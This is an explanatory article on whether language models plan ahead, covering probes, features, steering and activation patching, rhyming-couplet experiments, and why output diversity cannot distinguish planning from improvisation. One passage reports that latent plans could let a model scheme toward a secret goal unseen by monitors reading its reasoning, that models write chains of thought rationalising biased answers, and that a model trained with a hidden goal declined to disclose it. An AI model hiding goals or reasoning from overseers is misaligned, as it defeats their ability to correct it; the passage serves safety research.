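# Do Learned Models Plan Ahead? The Evidence, and Why Varied Output Is Not Planning

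## What does it mean to say that a model plans ahead?

Most researchers who study the insides of language models use "planning ahead" to mean that a model selects something it will produce later and shapes the steps before it to fit. The question of whether a model plans arises for two kinds of neural network: language models, which write text one small unit at a time, and game-playing networks, which pick one move at a time. Neither design requires the network to compute anything about later steps. Researchers can now test whether some networks do so anyway by reading the numbers inside a network while it runs and changing them to see the effect.

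### From a prompt to the next word

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. The model splits the user's text, the prompt, into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer and token position, it computes a long list of numbers called activations. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main components of the model. Multi-layer perceptrons process information within a single position, and attention layers move information between positions. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities.

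Jurafsky and Martin's example is the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program then picks a word at random, weighted by these probabilities. If it picks "all", the program adds that word to the context and runs the model again, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the text ends.

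Chance enters only at the draw, and whoever runs the model can turn it up, down or off. Greedy decoding turns it off by always taking the most probable token. A setting called temperature does the rest. In the form that course slides from the University of Washington give, a token *w* with score *s(w)* has, at temperature *T*, the probability

$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

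Suppose the vocabulary contained only the four words above, and the probabilities given were for a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" would rise from 0.44 to about 0.58, and "that" would fall to 0.02. At 2, the probabilities would be about 0.35 and 0.15. The model's scores, and the activations that produce them, are identical in all three cases.

The model outputs one token per step, but attention lets every later position use the activations at earlier ones. Whatever the network computed at the end of a poem's first line therefore remains available as the model writes each word of the second. The common remark that a language model "only predicts the next token" is true of its output at each step, but it does not settle whether the model plans, because it does not describe what the network has computed by then.

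### One couplet, two ways to write it

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and asked it to complete the rhyming couplet. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line had to make sense after the first and end on a rhyme.

A model could do this in two ways, which *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes using the same couplet. In improvisation, the model chooses each word based on what has come so far. It writes "His hunger was like a starving" because those words plausibly follow a line about a man and a carrot, and it looks for a word that rhymes with "grab it" and suits the sentence only when it reaches the last word. In planning, the model chooses "rabbit" before it writes "His", then picks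 the words in between, including the comparison with a starving animal, so that the line can end with "rabbit".

The finished line would be the same whether the model planned it or improvised it. A model that improvised could reach "rabbit" without much luck, since a carrot and a starving creature already make the word likely. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, reports that the researchers expected to find improvisation and changed their minds only after looking inside the model.

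A model can plan without committing to a single target. At the line break, a network might represent both "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme. Commitment means that one target has been selected and all the remaining steps lead toward it. A model could keep two candidates through half a line and commit only when a phrase like "like a" has made one of them the easier ending. Plans also differ in their planning horizon, which is the number of steps before the target at which the plan starts to influence what the model does. The horizon is six words if "rabbit" influences the line from its opening word, and one word if it influences only "starving".

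### Forward and backward planning

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, the model creates a representation at an early position that encodes properties of a later goal token. In backward planning, the model uses that representation to generate the tokens in between. "Backward" refers to the direction of the reasoning, from a goal to the steps that suit it, though the model still generates text from left to right.

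Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use the same two terms but define them more strictly. Given an input of *n* tokens, a model plans forward only if a representation *causes* it to output a specific token or concept *t* at position *n + k*, where *k* is greater than 1, so that at least one other token comes first. It plans backward only if the same representation also causes it to produce a context that "licenses" *t*, meaning wording in which *t* fits. Maar and colleagues introduce causation later, in their definition of successful planning, which requires the early representation to play a causal part in producing the goal token and the tokens in between to make that token more likely. The two papers largely agree on what complete planning involves, but they differ on whether an early representation with no causal effect should count as forward planning.

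Hanna and Ameisen are right to define forward planning causally, so that a model plans only if an early representation of the target makes the model produce it later. Their counterexamples show why predictability isn't enough. Suppose a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A researcher could easily train a classifier to predict the token three places ahead from the model's activations at the 4, because the 4 already determines that this token will be 10. But the model is following a rule for adding two, and doesn't need to represent the 10 in advance. A model that repeats the same token forever is even more predictable and has even less need of a plan. The causal definition excludes these cases, where a later token can be read from the model's activations even though they contain no plan.

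Their other example shows how forward planning could occur without backward planning. A model reads "The capital of Texas" and continues with "is Austin". It may well represent Austin already at the word "Texas", and deleting that representation may well stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would satisfy the forward condition. But anyone can predict the "is" in between without knowing the capital, and there is backward planning only if the Austin representation helps to cause that "is".

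In another example from the same paper, "Someone who handles financial records is" calls for "an accountant", and here the article does depend on the noun. English uses "an" before "accountant" and "a" before "bookkeeper", so a model that chooses the article to fit the noun must have some representation of the noun before writing it. This is about the smallest possible plan, since it looks only one word ahead, but it has both parts of a plan, a representation of a later word and an earlier word chosen to fit it.

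This leaves a middle case, in which an early representation determines the last word of a line but doesn't affect the words before it. The model has chosen its ending in advance but hasn't written towards it. Hanna and Ameisen don't call this "planning", because they require both conditions. Their requirement is sensible, since the idea of planning was interesting in the first place because the end of a line might explain its middle.

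### Plans in the activations and plans on the page

Chatbot users often see models plan in the everyday sense. The model writes an outline and then fills it in, or writes out its reasoning step by step (a chain of thought) before it answers. Maar and colleagues call this explicit planning, because the plan is part of the output. Planning is implicit when the plan exists only in the activations. Hanna and Ameisen call this latent planning, as does *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which asks whether models form internal representations of future outputs that shape the text but that no test of behaviour can detect.

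Once a model writes an explicit plan, the plan becomes part of the context, and later tokens depend on it much as they depend on a prompt. We can read this plan without special tools, but it may not be the plan that matters. Maar and colleagues point to experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023), who biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models frequently wrote chains of thought rationalising those answers. In such cases, the model may have been following an implicit plan beneath the explicit one, with the answer as the target and the written reasoning as the path to it.

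Implicit plans matter in practice because one way to supervise an AI system is to read what it writes, above all its reasoning, and an implicit plan does not appear there. Hanna and Ameisen warn that latent planning could allow a model to scheme, meaning to work towards a secret goal, without alerting an outside monitor. Nainani and colleagues raise the same concern about unintended goals and concealed reasoning. Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal. The model tended not to disclose the goal when asked directly, but the researchers found traces of it in the activations. Choosing a rhyme a few words early is very different from scheming, and Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning in the models they examined. But an experimenter can identify, remove and replace a planned rhyme, which nobody can yet do with most of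 what an overseer would want to know about.

### A dispute over the word

So far, "planning" has loosely meant that a target shapes the steps before it. Lindsey, Nainani, Maar, Hanna and their respective co-authors all use some version of this definition.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, "planning" usually has a stricter meaning. An agent that plans predicts where different courses of action would lead, compares the results and acts on the best. The standard example is MuZero, a game-playing system that searches over a model of its environment before each move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) loosened the definition just enough to investigate whether a network without such a built-in model could also plan. They define plans as sequences of potential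 future actions. To qualify as planning, an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence, but it can make those predictions in any way. They add that neuroscientists understand planning similarly.

Sokoban, the puzzle that Bush and colleagues study, shows why the evaluation step is needed. The player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked squares, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Knowing which square a box should end up on is of limited use, because a short route to it may include such a push. An agent can find that out in advance only by working through what the pushes would do.

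In the couplet, the model plans in the loose sense if a representation of "rabbit" at the line break helps cause both the last word and the words leading up to it. To plan in the strict sense, the model must also represent something of how a line ending in "rabbit" would go and how one ending in "habit" would go, and choose between them on that basis. Finding both words active at the line break does not establish this. Both may be active simply because they rhyme with the first line, and the model may write the more strongly active one without having evaluated a line for either.

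Authors do not always use "planning" in one sense. Hanna and Ameisen introduce it as reasoning about which actions to take, and in what order, to reach a goal. However, a representation can meet both of their conditions without the model weighing alternatives. Nainani and colleagues go further in their introduction and refer to "intentional processes", but their tests, which look for an early representation of a later token and for its effects on the output, could not detect an intention. Readers who rely on the introductions to interpret the results will read too much into the results.

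The distinction also helps with a well-known objection. Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) argue that a system which spends a constant amount of time on each token cannot, on its own, be doing principled reasoning, and Maar and colleagues accept that the argument applies naturally to implicit planning. The argument is a serious objection to planning in the strict sense, because comparing alternatives takes more work as they grow in number and length. It is a very weak objection to planning in the loose sense, since holding on to one rhyme takes little computation. Maar and colleagues also reply that people are poor planners in general and still plan ahead when they speak. Even in the strict sense, a fixed amount of computation may limit how much planning a network can do without making planning impossible. The Sokoban network performs exactly three rounds of internal computation per move,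 yet Bush and colleagues conclude that it forms and evaluates plans.

### Probes, features, steering and patching

Four research tools supply nearly all of the evidence, and each bears on a different part of the definitions above.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activations, such as the rhyme that will end the next line. Most probes are linear. For each possible answer, they multiply the activations by learned weights and add up the products, then choose the answer with the highest total. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

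Researchers can find features without deciding beforehand what to look for, as they must with a probe. Features come from an auxiliary network that learns to reproduce part of the model's computation with only a few of its units active at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations that ideally stands for one recognisable concept, such as "rabbit". Researchers name a feature by checking which texts activate it most. Lindsey and colleagues used an auxiliary network with 30 million features, and caution that it captures the original model incompletely and imperfectly.

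Steering is a causal test in which the experimenter adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, or subtracts one, while the model is generating text, and looks at how the output changes. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", Maar and colleagues take the average activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and add the difference at the end of a new first line. Steering too strongly can reduce the output to nonsense, so Nainani and colleagues do not count such cases as evidence of a plan.

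In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of the model into a chosen place in another, then let the second run continue. If its output shifts towards that of the first run, the copied activations cause at least part of the difference between the runs. By repeating the swap at different layers and positions, researchers can work out where the network represents a target and the path by which it affects later words.

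## Can the variety of a model's outputs show whether it plans?

All four of these tools need access to a network's activations, which users of commercial models rarely have. Anyone can send a model the same prompt a hundred times and compare the answers, but their variety is not a reliable sign of whether the model plans. The model may seem to be working from an outline if nearly all the answers make the same points in the same order, and to be improvising if they differ widely.

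The variety of a model's outputs can't show whether it plans, because a model that plans and one that improvises can produce exactly the same samples. Samples are still good evidence of what a model is likely to write.

### Measuring diversity

Output diversity is the degree to which a model's outputs differ when someone samples the same prompt many times. One standard measure is entropy, which is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely. If outcome *i* has probability $p_i$, the entropy in bits is

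$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin toss has 1 bit, and a fair choice among four words has 2. The four continuations of "So long and thanks for" have 1.75 bits at a temperature of 1, 1.35 at 0.5 and 1.93 at 2. For whole texts, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, spread the entropy over the *N* tokens of the output and turn it into a branching factor,

$$B = 2^{H/N}$$

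which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. They found that the training which turns a raw language model into an assistant cuts this number by a factor of two to five, and at the start of an answer sometimes from about 12 to 1.2.

Calculating entropy requires the model's probabilities. Researchers who have only the texts can calculate what share of the n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive tokens, are distinct. They can also measure how similar the samples are by counting how many contain the same long n-gram or by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate network assigns to a text, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings.

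These measures can move in opposite directions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, a family of open models, through its stages of training. When asked for stories, the finished reasoning model used more varied words than the base model (the model before any assistant training), but its stories were more similar to each other. An n-gram measure of diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished one, while the average distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

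Two answers can also get a high similarity score when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that different language models have converged on the same few ideas. The original researchers had treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas also passed this threshold. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remained, but much of the similarity came from answering the same question.

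They also collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models and had a language model label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. Weighted by frequency, the comparisons were as varied as a set of 6.23 equally common ones. But many answers listed several metaphors, and among those that gave only one, the figure was 1.86. So even establishing that a model's outputs are narrow takes some care.

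### Diversity without planning, and planning without diversity

Raising the temperature makes a model's first draw more varied without changing the network's activations at that point. After "So long and thanks for", a higher temperature raises the entropy of the first draw from 1.35 bits to 1.93, but any planning the network has done by then is the same.

A model that always counts 2, 4, 6 produces no variety and doesn't need a plan. Under greedy decoding, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" also gives the same output every time, but it has planned if a representation of "accountant" leads it to write "an".

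Varied output can also be produced with or without planning. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, point out that a model can write new sentences on the pattern of "the cat chased a rat" by picking each word as it comes. It only has to put a verb after the subject and an object after the verb. They contrast this with the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." To make up a riddle like this, someone has to find the word that links shoes and spies before writing the question, even though that word appears last. A model that found a new linking word each time and built a question around it would plan every riddle and hardly ever repeat itself.

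Karouzos and colleagues separated diversity from explicit planning in a real model. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 writes a chain of thought before it answers, and they suppressed this by filling in an empty reasoning block in advance. Accuracy fell by 18% on a set of school mathematics problems and by 32% on harder geometry problems. The diversity of the final answers barely changed on nearly every task, though it rose slightly for stories. The written reasoning had been doing a lot of work, and nobody could have told from the spread of the answers whether it was there. (They measured only the answers, so the reasoning itself may have been more or less varied.)

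### One set of samples, two mechanisms

A small invented example shows why more samples would not help. Suppose the second line of the carrot couplet has an opening, either "like a" or "a powerful", and an ending, either "rabbit" or "habit". Someone samples it many thousands of times and finds these proportions:

| | ends in "rabbit" | ends in "habit" |
|---|---|---|
| opens with "like a" | 0.4 | 0.1 |
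| opens with "a powerful" | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Probability theory allows two ways of writing this joint distribution:

$$P(\text{opening}, \text{ending}) = P(\text{ending})\,P(\text{opening} \mid \text{ending}) = P(\text{opening})\,P(\text{ending} \mid \text{opening})$$

Each is also a procedure for producing the lines. An ending-first system picks "rabbit" or "habit" with probability 0.5 each, then picks an opening to fit. It picks "like a" with probability 0.8 for "rabbit" and 0.2 for "habit". An opening-first system picks "like a" or "a powerful" with probability 0.5 each, and only then picks an ending. It picks "rabbit" with probability 0.8 after "like a" and 0.2 after "a powerful".

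Both systems produce "like a" with "rabbit" at a rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and they agree on the other three combinations too. Any statistic computed from the samples is therefore the same for both. The entropy of the pair is 1.72 bits, and the branching factor is about 1.82 if the opening and the ending each count as one step.

It might seem that the link between openings and endings gives the planner away, since "like a" so often goes with "rabbit". The usual measure of such a link is mutual information, the number of bits that one part reveals about the other:

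$$I = H(\text{opening}) + H(\text{ending}) - H(\text{opening}, \text{ending}) = 1 + 1 - 1.72 = 0.28$$

But mutual information is symmetric. It is 0.28 bits whether the ending shaped the opening or the opening shaped the ending.

An experimenter can distinguish the two systems by intervening on them. Suppose the experimenter suppresses "rabbit" before the line starts. The ending-first system can then choose only "habit", and it opens lines ending in "habit" with "like a" just 20% of the time, so the probability of that opening drops from 0.5 to 0.2. In the opening-first system the probability stays at 0.5, because that system chooses the opening before the ending. Both systems now end every line in "habit", so only the earlier words distinguish them. Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a real model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

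The argument extends to texts of any length. For any prompt *x* and any output of *N* tokens,

$$P(y_1, \ldots, y_N \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

In principle, some system could reproduce a model's behavior on any number of prompts by looking up each token's probability from the tokens before it, without representing anything later. For a hard task, though, the lookup table might have to be absurdly large, and working from the ending might be much easier for a real network with limited capacity and training. Good performance on a hard task can therefore make improvisation an implausible explanation, but diverse output by itself does not.

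### What is still open when the prompt ends

The ending-first system began by picking an ending at random, which a language model cannot do. Randomness enters only when a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, which has not yet happened at the end of the prompt. Running the same prompt a hundred times therefore produces identical activations at its last token, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware.

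Suppose fifty of the hundred couplets end in "rabbit" and fifty in "habit". The network was in the same state at the line break in every run, so it cannot have settled on "rabbit" in some runs and "habit" in others. Both endings were still possible at that point, and the draws that followed decided between them.

A network can nevertheless work from the ending. It can hold both candidates at once, each with a weight, and average over them to get the probability of the opening:

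$$P(\text{like a}) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$$

If the program then draws "like a", the network can raise the weight of "rabbit" to 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break would again reduce "like a" to 0.2. So if a language model plans and still ends its lines in different ways, it is planning without commitment, at least at the end of the prompt.

"Open" means only that more than one ending can still occur. The opening-first system also leaves both endings open, but it represents neither of them. A hundred identical endings would not prove that the network had committed to an ending in advance, because it might reach the last word with no preparation at a point where only one word fits.

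Sampling can show when a model's final answer becomes predictable. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) describes how the likelihood of each final answer changes as GPT-3.5 generates one token after another. In some cases, a single token shifted the model abruptly from low to high confidence in one answer. The answer was therefore still undecided just before that token, even where the finished text sounded confident. Sampling doesn't show whether the network then represents the answer and writes towards it. To find that out, researchers have to examine its activations.

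### Anchor spans

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) made the most direct attempt to find a plan by comparing samples. They studied how a base model changes after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to maximise a reward based on people's preferences between answers. For each of 80 short prompts, such as one asking for the main differences between Python and JavaScript, they drew 100 answers from versions of Llama 2 with and without RLHF.

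Comparing the models at the same sampling setting would have been unfair, because RLHF models produce less varied text. At the same setting, 81% of the four-token sequences from the largest base model were unique, against 44% after RLHF. Li and colleagues therefore restricted the base model's choices more tightly. They used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold *p*. With *p* at 0.7 for the base model and 0.9 for the RLHF model, the shares of unique sequences roughly matched, at 49% and 44%.

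The RLHF answers still repeated one another in long stretches. On average, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of the answers to a prompt, and about a quarter of the answers shared a sequence of 25 tokens, roughly a sentence. Li and colleagues then aligned the hundred answers with MAFFT, a program biologists use to align DNA and protein sequences. They looked for "anchor spans", passages of at least 30 characters that appeared word for word at the same place in the alignment in at least 20% of the answers. In the examples they show, the RLHF answers contain several of these spans in the same order, with more varied text in between, while the base model's answers have no such shared structure.

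Li and colleagues describe the spans as an implicit blueprint and take them as a sign that RLHF models think ahead, though they also write, more cautiously, that these models "may indeed be planning". Their finding about the text is a good one, because two models can have about the same share of distinct n-grams but distribute them quite differently, and the usual count doesn't show the difference.

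But the pattern can arise without a plan. If a town has one bridge, everybody who drives north crosses it, including drivers who choose each turn as they reach it. Similarly, an answer about programming languages could arrive at a stock phrase introducing JavaScript because that phrase is a likely next step after almost anything the model might have written about Python. The span is part of a blueprint only if some representation of it is present earlier and affects the text leading up to it. Li and colleagues did not remove such a representation to see whether the earlier text changed.

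Li and colleagues trained linear probes on a late layer of the smaller Llama 2 model to predict tokens up to three places beyond the next one. The probes did better on the RLHF model's own text than on the base model's, which the researchers attribute to the RLHF text being more predictable. Probes would also predict later tokens from the activations of a model that counts in twos.

The theoretical argument is more interesting because it explains why planning and narrow output might go together. Planning is pointless for an agent whose actions don't affect what happens next. A base model is in a milder version of this position, since its own random sampling keeps producing text it could not foresee. A model that learns to write long answers for a reward may therefore learn to return to familiar passages, from which it can predict the rest. This would make planning easier but also less necessary,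 because a model writing familiar text can do well by taking the obvious next step each time.

### A plan or a narrower distribution?

The same difficulty had already come up over rhymes, in the comments on Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post about how a model can lose variety after further training and keep returning to a few responses. One commenter had noticed that ChatGPT wrote flawless rhyming verse but almost no other kind, and suspected that it planned its rhymes more than earlier models did. Another guessed that it looked ahead no more than earlier models but gave more weight to what it found. The first commenter conceded that the two explanations would be hard to tell apart.

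Suppose a base model finds a good rhyme for every line but uses it only 40% of the time, because it imitates poems on the web, which often break off or give way to commentary. If further training raised that to 99%, the model would seem much better at rhyming, although it would find its rhymes exactly as it did before. The commenter doubted that the model's probabilities would settle the question, since the training distorts them. Forcing the model to continue from text it would not normally write wouldn't settle it either, because a model can write badly after unfamiliar text for reasons unrelated to planning. The commenter suggested the question as a test for interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside networks.

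*Mysteries of mode collapse* also relays an anecdote from the researcher Paul Christiano about a model that OpenAI had accidentally trained too hard to produce positive text. Whatever the prompt, the model's story ended up at a wedding party. At least once, it broke off the story and started an unrelated one about a wedding. The model might have planned the wedding from the first sentence, or it might have made each sentence a little happier than the last until it could get no happier. Nobody seems to have investigated the mechanism.

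Later work further supports the narrower-distribution explanation. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually falls as an output gets longer, even when the prompt is a string of random characters, which gives the model nothing meaningful to plan. When they replaced the first part of a model's text with random tokens, the branching factor rose sharply, then fell again as the model continued. The model became more predictable because it was conditioning on more of its own text. Yang and colleagues suggest at one point that the decline may reflect a plan for the rest of the output, but this inference is weak because the decline also occurs with random prompts.

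They also had a base model, Llama-3-70B, write answers while a much smaller assistant model supplied the next word wherever the base model was unsure. A few such words, mostly near the start, were enough to lower the branching factor of what followed. Yang and colleagues think assistant training works largely by steering the model to stock openings such as "Sure" that lead into predictable text the base model could already write. If they are right, a model's outputs can become much less varied without the model getting any better at planning ahead.

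One of their experiments seems to show the opposite, but its result is poor evidence that the model commits to a path until someone explains it. They cut a reasoning model's answers at the 25th or the 200th token, sampled new continuations, and saw accuracy drop sharply, which they interpret as a sign of such commitment. But as they describe the procedure, the new continuations come from the same distribution as the old ones, so accuracy should be the same on average. Some other difference in how they drew or scored the answers must have caused the drop.

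The timing of the loss also matters, because Li and colleagues connect narrow output with learning to act for a reward. Karouzos and colleagues traced a loss of 62% of the base model's diversity in the reasoning version of Olmo 3 to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate example answers written by two other models. Later reinforcement learning restored a little diversity. Yang and colleagues likewise found, in a different set of models, that imitation lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and that training on preferences then lowered it only to 2.17. But the non-reasoning version of Olmo 3 lost a further 23% of the base model's diversity when it learned from preferences. Still, much of the narrowing appears when models learn to imitate a narrow set of examples, which doesn't require planning.

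A model's outputs also become less varied when it makes fewer mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss in diversity remained on one programming benchmark, while 83% remained on a test of following instructions. On the programming tasks, most of the loss therefore came from fewer wrong answers rather than from the model settling on one approach.

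### When planning increases diversity

Li and colleagues associate planning with repetition, but a plan can also be what makes two outputs differ. If *Y* is the output, *Z* is the plan behind it, and a reader can always tell from the output which plan the model used, then

$$H(Y) = H(Z) + H(Y \mid Z)$$

The first term is the variety of the plans, which can be arbitrarily large. The second is the variety that remains once the plan is fixed, which is small when the model follows its plan closely. Total variety may therefore go up or down when a model starts to plan.

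Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, used the first term. A model that tries a programming problem 200 times tends to write the same wrong program with small changes, so they varied the plan instead. Their method, PlanSearch, prompts the model for a few observations about the problem and forms every subset of up to two of them. Four observations give 11 subsets, including the empty one. PlanSearch then prompts for further observations based on each subset and has the model turn the results into solutions in plain English, then into code.

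With PlanSearch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found a correct program within 200 attempts for 77.0% of recent competitive programming problems, compared with 55.6% with ordinary repeated sampling. Its success rate on a single attempt fell, as expected when attempts are spread over more ideas, many of them bad. Wang and colleagues also measured variety by having a language model judge whether pairs of programs used the same idea. They preferred this measure to entropy because trivial rewrites of one program can have as much entropy as programs built on different ideas. Methods that produced different ideas more often gained more from extra attempts.

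An earlier experiment of theirs shows that the second term can be small. They had GPT-4o-mini write five solution sketches for each of 75 problems, then 25 programs from each sketch. The programs from a given sketch tended to nearly all pass or nearly all fail, so the model's plan largely determined the outcome.

These plans are explicit, and it is the search program that forces them apart, so PlanSearch does not show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet plans in its activations. Nagarajan and colleagues study plans that never reach the page. In one of their tasks, a small network learns an invented family tree from examples that name two siblings and then their parent. It must then produce correct triples that it has not seen. The parent comes last, like the answer to the riddle about spies, but the easiest way to produce a triple is to pick the parent first and then two of its children. With *c* and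 *c′* for the children and *p* for the parent, the two routes are

$$P(p)\,P(c \mid p)\,P(c' \mid p) = P(c)\,P(c' \mid c)\,P(p \mid c, c')$$

As with the couplet, two networks that had learned these perfectly would produce identical samples, but they would need different amounts of training. With 100 parents who have 50 children each, the parent-first network has to learn 5,000 links between parents and children, while the other has to learn 245,000 ordered pairs of siblings.

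Nagarajan and colleagues argue that ordinary training pushes a network towards the less efficient method. The training text shows both children before the parent, so the network can look up the parent they share, and training does little to make it choose one in advance. They therefore also trained networks to predict several tokens at once without seeing the ones in between. They scored each network by the share of its outputs that were correct, new and different from one another. For a language model with two billion parameters, the change raised this score nearly fivefold on the family-tree task and a related one.

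In this experiment, diversity is some evidence of planning. The researchers knew exactly what the networks had seen, and a network that improvised should have struggled to produce new triples from so few examples. Nobody outside the companies knows a commercial model's training data that well. Even here the evidence is indirect, because Nagarajan and colleagues measured outputs and did not check whether the networks represented the parent before producing the first child.

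To get around the limits of a fixed prompt, Nagarajan and colleagues also used a method they call seed-conditioning. They put a string of meaningless random characters before each training example and used new strings at test time. The network then produced varied and correct triples even under greedy decoding, which doesn't sample tokens at random. Each string makes a different prompt, so the activations can differ from the start and the network can, in principle, commit to a single parent in each run. The researchers speculate that this is easier than processing many candidates at once and averaging over them at every token.

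## What does it show if later words can be read from a model's activations?

Researchers usually use a probe first to test whether a network represents a later word before writing it. Even if the probe can predict the last word of a line from the activations at the line's start, the model may not have chosen that word yet. The prompt may make the word easy to guess, and the network may carry information that it never uses.

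### How to train and score a probe

To build a probe for the token *k* places ahead, a researcher runs the model on many texts and saves the activations $h_t$ at one layer and position in each. The label for each example is the token that comes *k* places later. A linear probe gives every possible token *w* the probability

$$P(y_{t+k} = w \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{a_w \cdot h_t + b_w}}{\sum_{w'} e^{a_{w'} \cdot h_t + b_{w'}}}$$

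and training adjusts the weights $a_w$ and $b_w$ to make the correct labels more probable. The researcher then scores the probe on texts that were not in its training data, and normally repeats all this for each layer and each distance.

Sampling limits how well any such probe can do. Because the activations at the end of the prompt are the same in every run, a probe there can be right only half the time if the model's couplets end equally often in "rabbit" and "habit". Greedy decoding removes this problem but creates another, because the prompt now determines the entire output. The network computes its activations *h* from the prompt *x*, so they cannot hold more information about the output *Y* than the prompt does:

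$$I(h; Y) \le I(x; Y)$$

We should expect activations to contain information about later words, because the prompt contains it too. A probe can show that the network has put this information into a form that a simple classifier can read, but only if the probe's score beats several baselines.

Token frequency is the easiest baseline to beat. A classifier that always predicts "the" will sometimes be right, and a bigram table, which lists the token that most often follows each token, will be right more often. A baseline that uses the prompt's text is harder to beat. A classifier given the words "carrot" and "grab it", but no activations, may still predict "rabbit". Only the probe's margin over that classifier is evidence about what the network itself computes.

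A probe may also be good at learning arbitrary labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a control task. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives a simple recipe for one. The researcher assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label, relabels the whole dataset accordingly, and trains the same kind of probe again. A probe that has merely learned to recognise "walk" and answer "verb" will do just as well when the random label for "walk" is "noun". The difference between the two scores is called selectivity:

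$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real labels}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control labels}}$$

A simpler control is to shuffle the real labels among the examples. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes models for geography, does this ten times and averages the results. For numeric targets, it reports how much smaller the probe's error is on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

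The labels have to be shuffled in a way that tests for the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore gives every position a fixed random label, and another shuffles the real labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

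Control tasks can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier scored 74% on random part-of-speech labels, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. Selectivity is usually measured by this gap, which made the method the least selective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The usual measure wrongly assumes that activations can't help predict random labels. They help because each random label is assigned to a word, and the activations help identify that word.

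For planning, the larger problem is that no control task can replace the text-only baseline. The activations could encode "rabbit" only in the sense that they encode "carrot", an earlier word that helps predict it. A probe could then still show high selectivity, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, takes to mean that the activations genuinely encode the property.

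### Reading the next few words

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the activations at a single layer and position reveal about up to three tokens beyond the next one. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the next token is "New" and the one beyond it is "York". The tests used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers.

One of their linear probes, which predicted tokens directly, had 4,096 inputs and 50,400 possible outputs. That makes over 200 million weights, which they trained on 100,000 examples, so even a linear probe can be too large to rule out memorisation.

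In their other approach, they copied the activations at "in" to the end of an unrelated prompt, such as "Please, tell me something about", and checked whether the model then continued with "New York City". A generic prompt may fail to bring the information out, so for each layer they also trained a prompt to do so, using ten input vectors that need not correspond to any words.

With the trained prompt, the transplant matched GPT-J's own choice of the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a bigram table. At layer 14, where the trained prompt did best, the linear probes scored only about 25%. Accuracy rose to 95% when the model was at least 90% confident and fell to 26% when its confidence was below 30%. Later tokens were easiest to read from the middle layers, and the next token from the last layer.

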